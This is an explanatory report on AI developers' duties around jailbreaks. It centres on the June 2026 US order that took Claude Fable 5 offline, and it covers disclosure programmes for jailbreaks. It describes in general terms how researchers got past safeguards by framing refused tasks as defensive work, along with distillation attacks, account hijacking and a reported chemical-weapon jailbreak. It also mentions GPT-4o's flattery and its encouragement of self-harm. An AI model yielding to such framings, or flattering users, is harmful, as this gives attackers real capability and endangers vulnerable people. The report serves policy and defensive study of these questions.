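# AI developers' duties to fix known jailbreaks, report misuse and comply with export controls

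## Jailbreaks, unauthorised access and the sources of a developer's duties

On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5, an AI model that the American company Anthropic had released three days earlier, after Amazon researchers found a way around the model's safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic's officials argued that the technique was simple and that other models could do the same. Does a government's request oblige a developer to fix a bypass that the developer considers harmless?

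A developer's duties depend partly on the law, but also a good deal on the technology, since a developer can hardly be obliged to fix something it has no means of fixing. It therefore helps to start with what a developer still controls once people are using its model.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Fable 5 is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It is hosted, which means that its weights (the numbers it learned in training, which are needed to run it) stay on servers controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners. A user types a prompt into an app, or a customer's software sends one through an API (an interface through which programs exchange requests). The server runs the model and sends back the answer over the internet, so the user never has a copy of the model.

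Every prompt and answer passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can place safeguards along the way. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several layers. Training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check the exchange as it happens and stop the model from responding when they detect a harmful request or answer. Fable 5's users then get a reply from an older model, Opus 4.8. Staff also review past use for patterns of abuse, and Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

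Hosting a model also lets its developer reverse mistakes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version.

OpenAI could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it published for anyone to download. Casper and colleagues put its downloads from the hosting site Hugging Face at over 3 million a month. Each copy runs on whatever hardware its holder chooses. If the developer supplied a filter alongside the model, the holder can leave it switched off. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights take a little more work to remove, but the holder can remove them by fine-tuning, which means further training on a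 chosen set of examples. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models for this purpose.

A hosting site can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by an international group of experts, counts as a real barrier to casual misuse. Removal does not affect copies people have already downloaded. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

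A legal duty to patch a model, or to cut off somebody's access, can therefore achieve very little once the weights are public. Most useful legal requirements for open-weight developers would have to apply before release. These could include removing hazardous material from the training data or giving a few testers access first. The evidence on filtering training data is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which it resisted malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. Casper and colleagues cite similar successes for dangerous biology, but also a test on gpt-oss in which filtering failed. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need very similar knowledge.

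Open weights also limit what a duty on hosted models can achieve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones. If that gap holds, an ability that a hosted model's safeguards keep from attackers today may be available some months later in a downloadable model whose safeguards can be removed. Fixing a jailbreak would still be useful, but much of the benefit would come from delaying attackers' access to the ability.

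### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Its severity depends mainly on how much restricted behaviour it unlocks.

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour. Some narrow jailbreaks unlock nothing dangerous, because developers set their classifiers to block more than they need to. Anthropic's classifiers refuse some requests that are probably innocent so that fewer harmful ones get through, and the company calls these requests a "safety margin". It calls a prompt that gets only into this margin a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak goes past the margin and unlocks one harmful behaviour that the developer meant to block.

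A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, describes it as a recipe that a user can apply repeatedly to get accurate, harmful information, and contrasts it with a model saying something toxic once. The difference matters because a serious cyberattack takes many steps, and someone whose jailbreak works for only one step faces the safeguards again at the next.

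Anthropic and Davies use "universal" in slightly different senses. Anthropic's definition depends on how many kinds of harmful task the technique opens up, while Davies's description depends on whether the technique keeps working through a long process. A prompt that reliably carried a user through every stage of making one particular toxin would count as universal under Davies's description but might not under Anthropic's definition. Anyone drafting a rule that applies only to universal jailbreaks would have to choose between the two.

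It is also hard to establish whether a model has a universal jailbreak, since testers can report only that they failed to find one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead estimates how much a jailbreak would cost an attacker. Its testers tried to make four leading models assist reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. They found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the estimated cost for the strongest of the four models was more than a hundred times that for the weakest. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did well compared with their competitors, but $14,000 is not much money to a criminal gang, let alone a state.

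Anthropic wrote in its June statement that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably beyond any developer at present, and that somebody will likely find universal jailbreaks in time. If so, every developer would breach a duty to make a model impossible to jailbreak. A workable rule would have to specify which jailbreaks a developer must respond to and how fast, and take into account that a fix (often a retrained classifier) tends to block more innocent requests as well. Somebody also has to classify each finding. Anthropic classed the June jailbreak as minor, but a person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company should have fixed it or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

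### Unauthorised access and misuse

Jailbreaks concern what a model will do for its user. Separate problems arise when the user should not have the model at all, and the term "unauthorised access" covers at least four different situations.

Theft of the weights is the most serious form of unauthorised access. Like someone who downloads an open-weight model, the thief can remove the safeguards and run the model unobserved, but the developer never meant to release this model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A developer that discovers such a theft can tell people about it but cannot take the weights back.

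Outsiders sometimes gain access to a hosted model that the developer has reserved for a chosen group. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to about 40 companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems. Neither account suggests that the weights left the servers, so Anthropic could still shut the intruders out once it found how they had got in.

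In a third situation, the attacker takes over a real customer's account. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a case from the security firm CrowdStrike in which attackers made nearly 200,000 API requests in two minutes. The customer is the immediate victim and may have to pay for the requests. To the developer, the requests appear to come from a company it has approved, so it can detect the attacker only from the pattern of requests.

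In distillation, a rival sends a hosted model enormous numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which copies some of the original's abilities without access to its weights. In one such effort, according to Anthropic figures cited in Just Security, a journal of law and national security, three Chinese laboratories drew more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulently opened accounts. That is an average of under 700 exchanges per account, which may not look unusual on any single account. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that three US agencies have since accused six companies of distillation and consider it central to how these companies build their models. If the agencies are right, a developer that tolerates mass querying lets rivals copy much of what it protects by guarding the weights.

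These cases differ from misuse by a legitimate customer, who pays for a valid account and then uses the model for something harmful or forbidden. Identity checks will not catch such a person, and the content of a request may not reveal the misuse either, because the same work can be criminal or legitimate. Anthropic makes this point in a later post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, using the example of breaking into computer systems, which security professionals do every day with the owner's permission. It distinguishes the two cases by who is acting and with what authorisation. Since Anthropic often cannot tell, it has chosen to block most such requests on Fable 5 for everyone until it can better limit them to people it trusts.

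Jailbreaks, unauthorised access and misuse can occur separately. Amazon's researchers jailbroke Fable 5 without misusing it. The forum users had no right to use Mythos Preview but, according to Fortune, had not used it for cyberattacks. A paying customer may get real help with an attack from a request so ordinary that it triggers no safeguard. A law that required developers to report unauthorised access would cover the forum users but not that customer, while a law about harmful use might cover the customer but not the forum users.

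### Four sources of a duty

A developer that learns of a jailbreak or an intruder could be obliged to act by a statute or regulation, an order addressed to the company, the prospect of liability if someone gets hurt, or a promise the company has made. An official's request does not, by itself, oblige a company to do anything.

A statute or regulation binds every developer that falls within its terms, whether or not an official contacts them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The European Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, as the think tank BISI noted in a commentary on the International AI Safety Report. However, legislators must define in advance what triggers a statutory duty. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response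 for Frontier AI Risks* warns that a broad definition makes serious reports hard to find among trivial ones, and that a vague one leads each company to report different things. Although the Forum's members are the large developers that would file the reports, the problem it describes is real.

An order addressed to one company can be much faster, as in June 2026. The government did not publish that order, so outsiders have had to infer its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely one. That Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security can penalise a company that goes ahead without one. As Anthropic described it, the order barred foreign nationals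 from using the models but did not direct anyone to repair a classifier. It put pressure on the company to fix the bypass only indirectly, by giving it a strong reason to do whatever would get the restriction lifted. Anthropic accepted in its statement that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. Just Security notes that without wider safety rules for AI, the Commerce Department may have only private, one-off directives to use.

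Courts impose liability, normally only after harm has occurred. Suppose that a criminal shuts down a hospital's computers using a jailbreak that the developer has known about for a month. The hospital could sue for negligence without a regulator's involvement, and a court would have to decide whether leaving the jailbreak open was unreasonable and whether it caused the damage. Anthropic's argument that other models could do the same would also be relevant to causation, because the hospital would struggle to show that a fix would have stopped an attacker who had half a dozen other models to choose from. A company that can foresee such a lawsuit has a reason to act before anyone is hurt.

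The remaining source of duties is a developer's own promises. When Anthropic announced on 30 June that Fable 5 would return the next day, it promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had a voluntary agreement since March 2025 to share information with one another, including about jailbreaks. Generally, no one can compel a company to keep such a promise, and the company decides for itself what counts as "significant". A partial exception is that the US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose public statements mislead consumers.

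A single act can fall under more than one of these headings. Reporting serious incidents is a legal requirement under the AI Act, and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others also committed to it when they signed the EU's Code of Practice, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as non-binding. This overlap can be harmful. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies would tell competitors less about new jailbreaks if doing so meant they also had to file a formal report with a regulator.

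## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On the afternoon of Friday 12 June 2026, US officials asked Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 down voluntarily, and a few hours later they sent the company a binding order. Most accounts of those hours come from people in the administration or close to Anthropic who spoke to reporters anonymously. On the record, David Sacks posted his version on X the next day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the government's letters, and Anthropic published two statements.

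### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has heavy safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for helping selected organisations find and repair flaws in their own software. Amazon joined Glasswing at its start and has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article that drew on interviews with more than half a dozen people involved in the dispute.

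That week Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and, Herrera and Nolan report, promptly told Anthropic. Accounts differ on how the news then reached the White House. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that it happened almost by accident. They said Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and the officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, including those of other companies. But in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, a report for Politico, Cai and Haslett (2026) cite a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was answering a request from the administration for feedback. Both accounts could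 be true if officials had already asked for feedback and Jassy happened to give it on that call. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks.

Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* makes a stronger claim, attributed to administration officials, that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the model's full hacking abilities. Neither outlet names the five or describes what any of them found. Anthropic said on 12 June that, as far as it understood, the government had received one potential jailbreak. Independent findings from six companies would be much better evidence than a single report from Amazon, but outsiders cannot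 assess the other five companies' findings without knowing who made them and what they were.

On Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to decide how to respond. They then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Two of the officials who spoke anonymously to Cai and Haslett said they were told Amodei was at a wellness retreat. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "absolutely false", and a person close to the company said that officials had asked for Amodei at around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes.

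An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, which the caller did not explain. Politico, Fortune, Fox Business and The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) also report the deadline. The outlets that give a source all cite an unnamed person close to Anthropic, possibly the same one, so the additional reports add little corroboration. But none of the officials quoted in these reports disputes the deadline.

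Amodei took part in three calls with roughly half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick. He argued that the bypass was narrow and so less dangerous than a universal jailbreak, and he asked for more time and information. Bessent told him that he was making a "bad decision", according to a senior White House official. Another official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt it had "proof", though it is unclear of what. Anthropic never denied that the technique worked, but it did deny that the technique unlocked anything dangerous, and no official has published what the NSA concluded about that.

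The 90-minute deadline would have expired at 2:30 p.m., but Lutnick's letter did not reach Anthropic until 5:21 p.m., so officials apparently kept talking for nearly three hours after the deadline. The senior White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had imposed export controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged or even asked, and that there had been only the deadline. An ultimatum followed by hours of argument could have left both impressions.

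In the letter, Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreign nationals anywhere access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government (2026) that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Bloomberg found no explanation in it of why the restrictions were needed, but a Reuters report carried by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said Lutnick had named the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might deploy the models. The accounts are at least partly compatible, because Lutnick could name a general danger without telling Anthropic what was wrong with its safeguards. Anthropic complained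 that he had given no specifics.

The restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. The company's other models stayed online.

An administration official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the models would have to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps in a few weeks. The next day Sacks gave a different condition for lifting the controls, that Anthropic repair the bypass. Anthropic could act on this second condition but could do very little about the first.

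### Whether Anthropic refused to act

Sacks gave the only account from the government's side by a named source. In a post quoted by NewKerala (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's hacking abilities, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix this or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," he wrote. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety after years of presenting itself as the careful company.

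Sacks may not have had firsthand knowledge. He had left the White House staff earlier in the year for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), and Cai and Haslett do not list him among the people on the calls. His post, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), summarizes what other people told him. He opens it by saying that he had talked to people inside and outside government and that he believed what followed to be true.

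Some of those other people may be the anonymous officials who spoke to reporters, most of whom claimed less than Sacks did. Cai and Haslett's sources said that Amodei "made no commitments" to pull the model. The official who spoke to Axios on the night of the order said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause. The closest support for Sacks comes from a person familiar with the administration's thinking, quoted in Axios' *They screwed us*, who said Anthropic's initial position was that it would do nothing because there was no real issue. A source close to the company told Axios that it had not refused to resolve the problem, and an unnamed source gave Fox Business the same denial. Anthropic did not address the accusation directly in either of its statements.

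Sacks said Amodei refused both to withdraw the model and to fix the bypass. Nobody disputes that Amodei did not withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked, and it stayed online until Anthropic received a binding order. Whether he also refused to fix the bypass is much less certain, because anonymous sources give conflicting accounts.

"Fix it or withdraw it" also poses a practical difficulty. Anthropic announced its eventual fix, a newly trained safety classifier, eighteen days later. It could perhaps have put in something cruder sooner, but probably not by half past two that afternoon. If the deadline was real, Anthropic could meet it only by taking the models down. The officials would then have seen a request for more time and information as a refusal, while Anthropic's engineers would have seen it as an ordinary first step.

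Officials also complained about the company's manner. One accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in its response and told Fox Business that the experience had destroyed trust. A person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that if the models could not be made impossible to jailbreak, the solution might be a change of attitude, so that everyone felt "safe, secure and happy". That may accurately describe how to get along with this administration, but it is nearly useless as a standard of conduct because a developer cannot know in advance how reassured an official needs to feel.

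A quick fix might not have prevented the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls on Anthropic before Fable 5 came out. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this in the conversations about the jailbreak. Sacks denied that the order was connected to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. If the Post is right, Amazon's finding triggered controls that part of the government already wanted.

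### Whether the government had approved the release

Officials also had a complaint that predated the jailbreak by a few days. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to submit their most advanced models to the government before releasing them widely. Unnamed administration officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order. Multiple sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case.

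According to Axios, Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the deployment of Fable 5. No named official or employee has backed that claim, and other people on Anthropic's side have made weaker ones. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release and that the government had not objected. Another person told Cai and Haslett much the same. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that it had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, but did not mention receiving approval.

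The testing is well established, since Cai and Haslett also report that both governments reviewed the model. It is plausible that officials did not object, and none quoted in these reports says otherwise. Explicit approval would be a much stronger defence, but it rests on the company's word. The two sides could have understood the same meetings differently. A company that announces a release date and hears no objection may take that as consent, while the officials may think they have only been kept informed.

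The executive order could not have required approval, because it was voluntary and, as Axios notes, explicitly avoided a licensing regime. It called for a formal process in which federal agencies would assess models' hacking abilities, but that process did not yet exist. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the agencies had until August to set it up. In June, honouring the order can therefore only have meant cooperating in a general way, and the testing looks like cooperation. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* nevertheless reads the officials as accusing Anthropic of releasing the model without explicit approval. One official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration first, which was a new requirement that the order did not contain.

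An official also complained to Axios that Anthropic had released the model knowing it could be jailbroken. This is true, and Anthropic had acknowledged the possibility at launch. Taken literally, the complaint would apply to every frontier model on the market.

### What Amazon's researchers found

The researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards by presenting a task, which the model would normally refuse, as routine defensive work. The model then identified vulnerabilities in the software they had given it.

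Anthropic privately showed Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security. Her post, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, is the fullest public description of the experiment, and when she wrote it she believed she was the only outside expert to have read the paper. The researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and the older Anthropic model Opus on open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. They then turned the models' answers into scripts that could test a repair, which took several manual steps.

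The researchers chose material in which they already knew where the flaws were, so the experiment can show only that a model recognises such flaws. Finding an unknown flaw in a large program that experts have already searched is much harder, and Mythos was alarming because it could do that.

The technique could still help an attacker. Kahn (2026) explains in Fortune that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so anyone who sees the repair also learns where the flaw was. On 30 June, Anthropic disclosed that in one case the model had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Its 12 June statement had mentioned only that the technique identified a few minor, already known flaws. The omission matters because Amazon's concerns centred on this kind of code, according to several people familiar with those concerns cited in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles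 cyber defenders*. Security teams call such code a proof of concept and use it to confirm that a flaw is real and that a repair works, but an attacker can use it as a starting point for an attack.

Anthropic's main answer was that Fable 5 had done nothing unusual. When Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, three less capable ones (its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also tested eight models on the single exploit demonstration, and all of them could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's line of small, cheap models.

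Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly needed this result, but there is some outside support for it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, told Axios that the findings did not appear to be unique to Anthropic's models. Moussouris wrote that other American models had almost all of Fable 5's capabilities and fewer guardrails. Inventing the comparison would also have been risky, because Amazon and the government both had the report and could repeat the tests. No official quoted in the coverage offered a contrary result.

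If the comparison is right, Amazon demonstrated something an attacker could already get elsewhere. But the comparison does not establish what else the same technique might have unlocked. Kahn notes that Mythos stood out because it could find several vulnerabilities and chain them into a complete attack without human help. If the bypass also worked on tasks of that kind, Haiku's ability to match Fable 5 on an easy problem would not show that the bypass posed little risk.

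Testers could answer this by applying the bypass to Fable 5 and checking whether it did any better than weaker models on software with flaws that Mythos can find and exploit but those models cannot. No public account describes such a test. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, while Sacks wrote that it allowed people to operate a cyberweapon, and neither has published anything that would let an outsider decide. On what is public, Anthropic has the stronger case, because it is reasonable to expect better evidence from the government when it takes a product away from what Anthropic says were hundreds of millions of people.

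Moussouris went further than Anthropic. She argued that the behaviour was not a bypass at all, because defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and check the repair. In her view, nobody could meaningfully fix it, and any attempt would make the model worse at defence. She is well qualified to judge, since she co-wrote the international standards on disclosing vulnerabilities and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. But Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, which is a reason for some caution. Officials objected to her because they regarded her as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios, but none of those quoted said she had misdescribed the paper.

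Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. Kahn reports that they argued Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so, and that other models, some of them Chinese, could review code in much the same way. Moussouris says that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper. Their signatures are therefore good evidence of what security professionals do with these models every day, but almost none of what Amazon found.

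### How the dispute ended

Talks began at once. On Saturday 13 June, Lutnick and Cairncross spoke with Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, and Sarah Heck, its head of public policy, according to Quartz (2026). Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. Herrera and Nolan write that the talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place.

The main disagreement seems to have been over what would count as a fix. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Two days after the talks broke down, Politico reported a more achievable plan. The two sides would restore access and work out together how to judge when a future jailbreak was dangerous, instead of requiring a model that could not be jailbroken.

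On Friday 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that the two sides had made "significant progress". He allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He wrote that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for these partners, but kept the right to change the list at any time. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported the letter. The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. Mythos 5 came back first although it had fewer safeguards, because the government could name every organisation that would use it, which it could not do for a public product. Axios, which saw the letter, could not establish how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns.

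Four days later, on Tuesday 30 June, Lutnick announced on X that he was lifting the 12 June letter's controls on both models. He cited an evaluation by his department's Bureau of Industry and Security of the risk of the models ending up in the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 had been on the market for less than four days before it went offline. It returned on Wednesday 1 July, more than eighteen days later.

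By then, Anthropic had made the government a set of promises. DW reports that Reuters saw a letter in which Lutnick said the company had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for security risks and deal with them. Anthropic's own list includes the promise about significant jailbreaks and another to give officials earlier access to new models.

The other was the new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also interrupts more innocent coding and debugging than the old one did. Moussouris was therefore wrong that nobody could block the behaviour, but right that blocking it would hinder legitimate users. Anthropic continued to describe the blocked behaviour as routine defensive work. It also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined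 the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI's researchers did think that of the original safeguards, their view is hard to reconcile with their department's decision on 12 June, but Anthropic is the only source for that view.

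## How jailbreaks are reported, ranked and fixed

Amazon's researchers could tell Anthropic about their bypass directly, because Amazon was a Glasswing partner and a major investor. A researcher without such connections first has to find someone at the developer who will read the report, which is hard at several large companies. The developer then usually decides for itself how serious the finding is, how soon to deal with it and when to call it fixed.

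### Where a researcher can report a jailbreak

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Gleave is the chief executive of FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a non-profit that works on AI safety. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers.

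OpenAI and Anthropic each run a bounty for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades their findings against criteria that the researchers cannot see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. If a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model, it is unclear whether the researcher may warn the competitor.

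Some secrecy is sensible because posting a working jailbreak before the developer has blocked it also gives it to criminals. This reason weakens once the developer has fixed the jailbreak, and it hardly applies to disclosing only that a jailbreak existed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. They would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

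Anthropic's programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 is already close to this. Anthropic launched it when it brought the model back, and runs it on HackerOne, a platform that handles flaw reports for many companies. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, report it to other developers, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing and covers only one model and one kind of harm.

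Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast with the weapons bounty to outside pressure, because the government had just taken Fable 5 offline over a hacking jailbreak. They may be right, but another possible reason is that a software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once people patch it, while instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous. That would justify strict secrecy about what the model produced, though not about whether a jailbreak existed.

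Other developers offer much less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, exclude jailbreaks from any flaw-reporting programmes they have. SpaceXAI provides an email address instead. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google's users can mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a legal complaint form, but neither option has space to explain how a jailbreak works.

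Google's reason for this policy is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which it says makes a disclosure programme the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's eighteen-day repair in June gives them some support, although it dealt with a single technique. In any case, Google's argument is a better reason to allow a long time for fixes than to provide no way of reporting jailbreaks.

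Researchers with good contacts at AI developers still can't be sure that their findings will lead to fixes. FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release, and Gleave knows people at others. He and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and never guarantee that they will act. A developer has a motive to understate how severe a finding is, since it may be advertising how well its model resisted outside testers, while researchers have a motive to overstate it because a severe finding helps their reputation. The essay relies on its authors' experience and contains no statistics on disputed severity ratings or missed deadlines, so it is hard to tell how often developers get the severity wrong.

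Developers also share jailbreaks with one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says its members' 2025 agreement covers information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to access a model without permission, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* says that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and that the Forum planned to try including developers outside its membership. It gave no numbers, so outsiders cannot tell whether a jailbreak reported to one member normally reaches the rest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel.

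### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

Software companies and security researchers had much the same argument decades ago and settled on coordinated disclosure. The researcher reports a flaw privately and keeps quiet for a limited period, typically a few months, while the company fixes it, and may then publish. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center has helped when a flaw affects several companies. It takes the report, arranges fixes with each company and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out.

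The researcher's freedom to publish puts pressure on the company to meet its deadline, because a company that does nothing for months will eventually have to explain itself to its customers. A permanent non-disclosure agreement removes that pressure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that such agreements have also been spreading through ordinary software bounties, to the annoyance of security researchers.

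Jailbreaks differ from software flaws in two ways that affect how soon the details should be published. The developer of a hosted model can update its safeguards for every user at once, whereas a software company must wait for customers to install a patch. This is a reason to publish jailbreaks sooner. But a software patch usually removes the faulty code, so publishing the details afterwards mainly endangers people who have not installed it. A published jailbreak can remain useful to attackers after a fix, because they can rework it until it gets past the new safeguard or try it on a model whose developer has done nothing.

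*Security Stress Test* (FAR.AI, 2026) found that a public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attacks on V4-Pro succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every area tested. Publishing the jailbreak had evidently not led to a fix, so embarrassment alone may not be enough to make developers fix jailbreaks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse modelled on the CERT Coordination Center. It would accept reports all year, grade them by one published standard, tell all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, and later publish how long each developer took to fix its model. Researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other American universities took a step toward this in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process.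 The tool depends on developers choosing to engage.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

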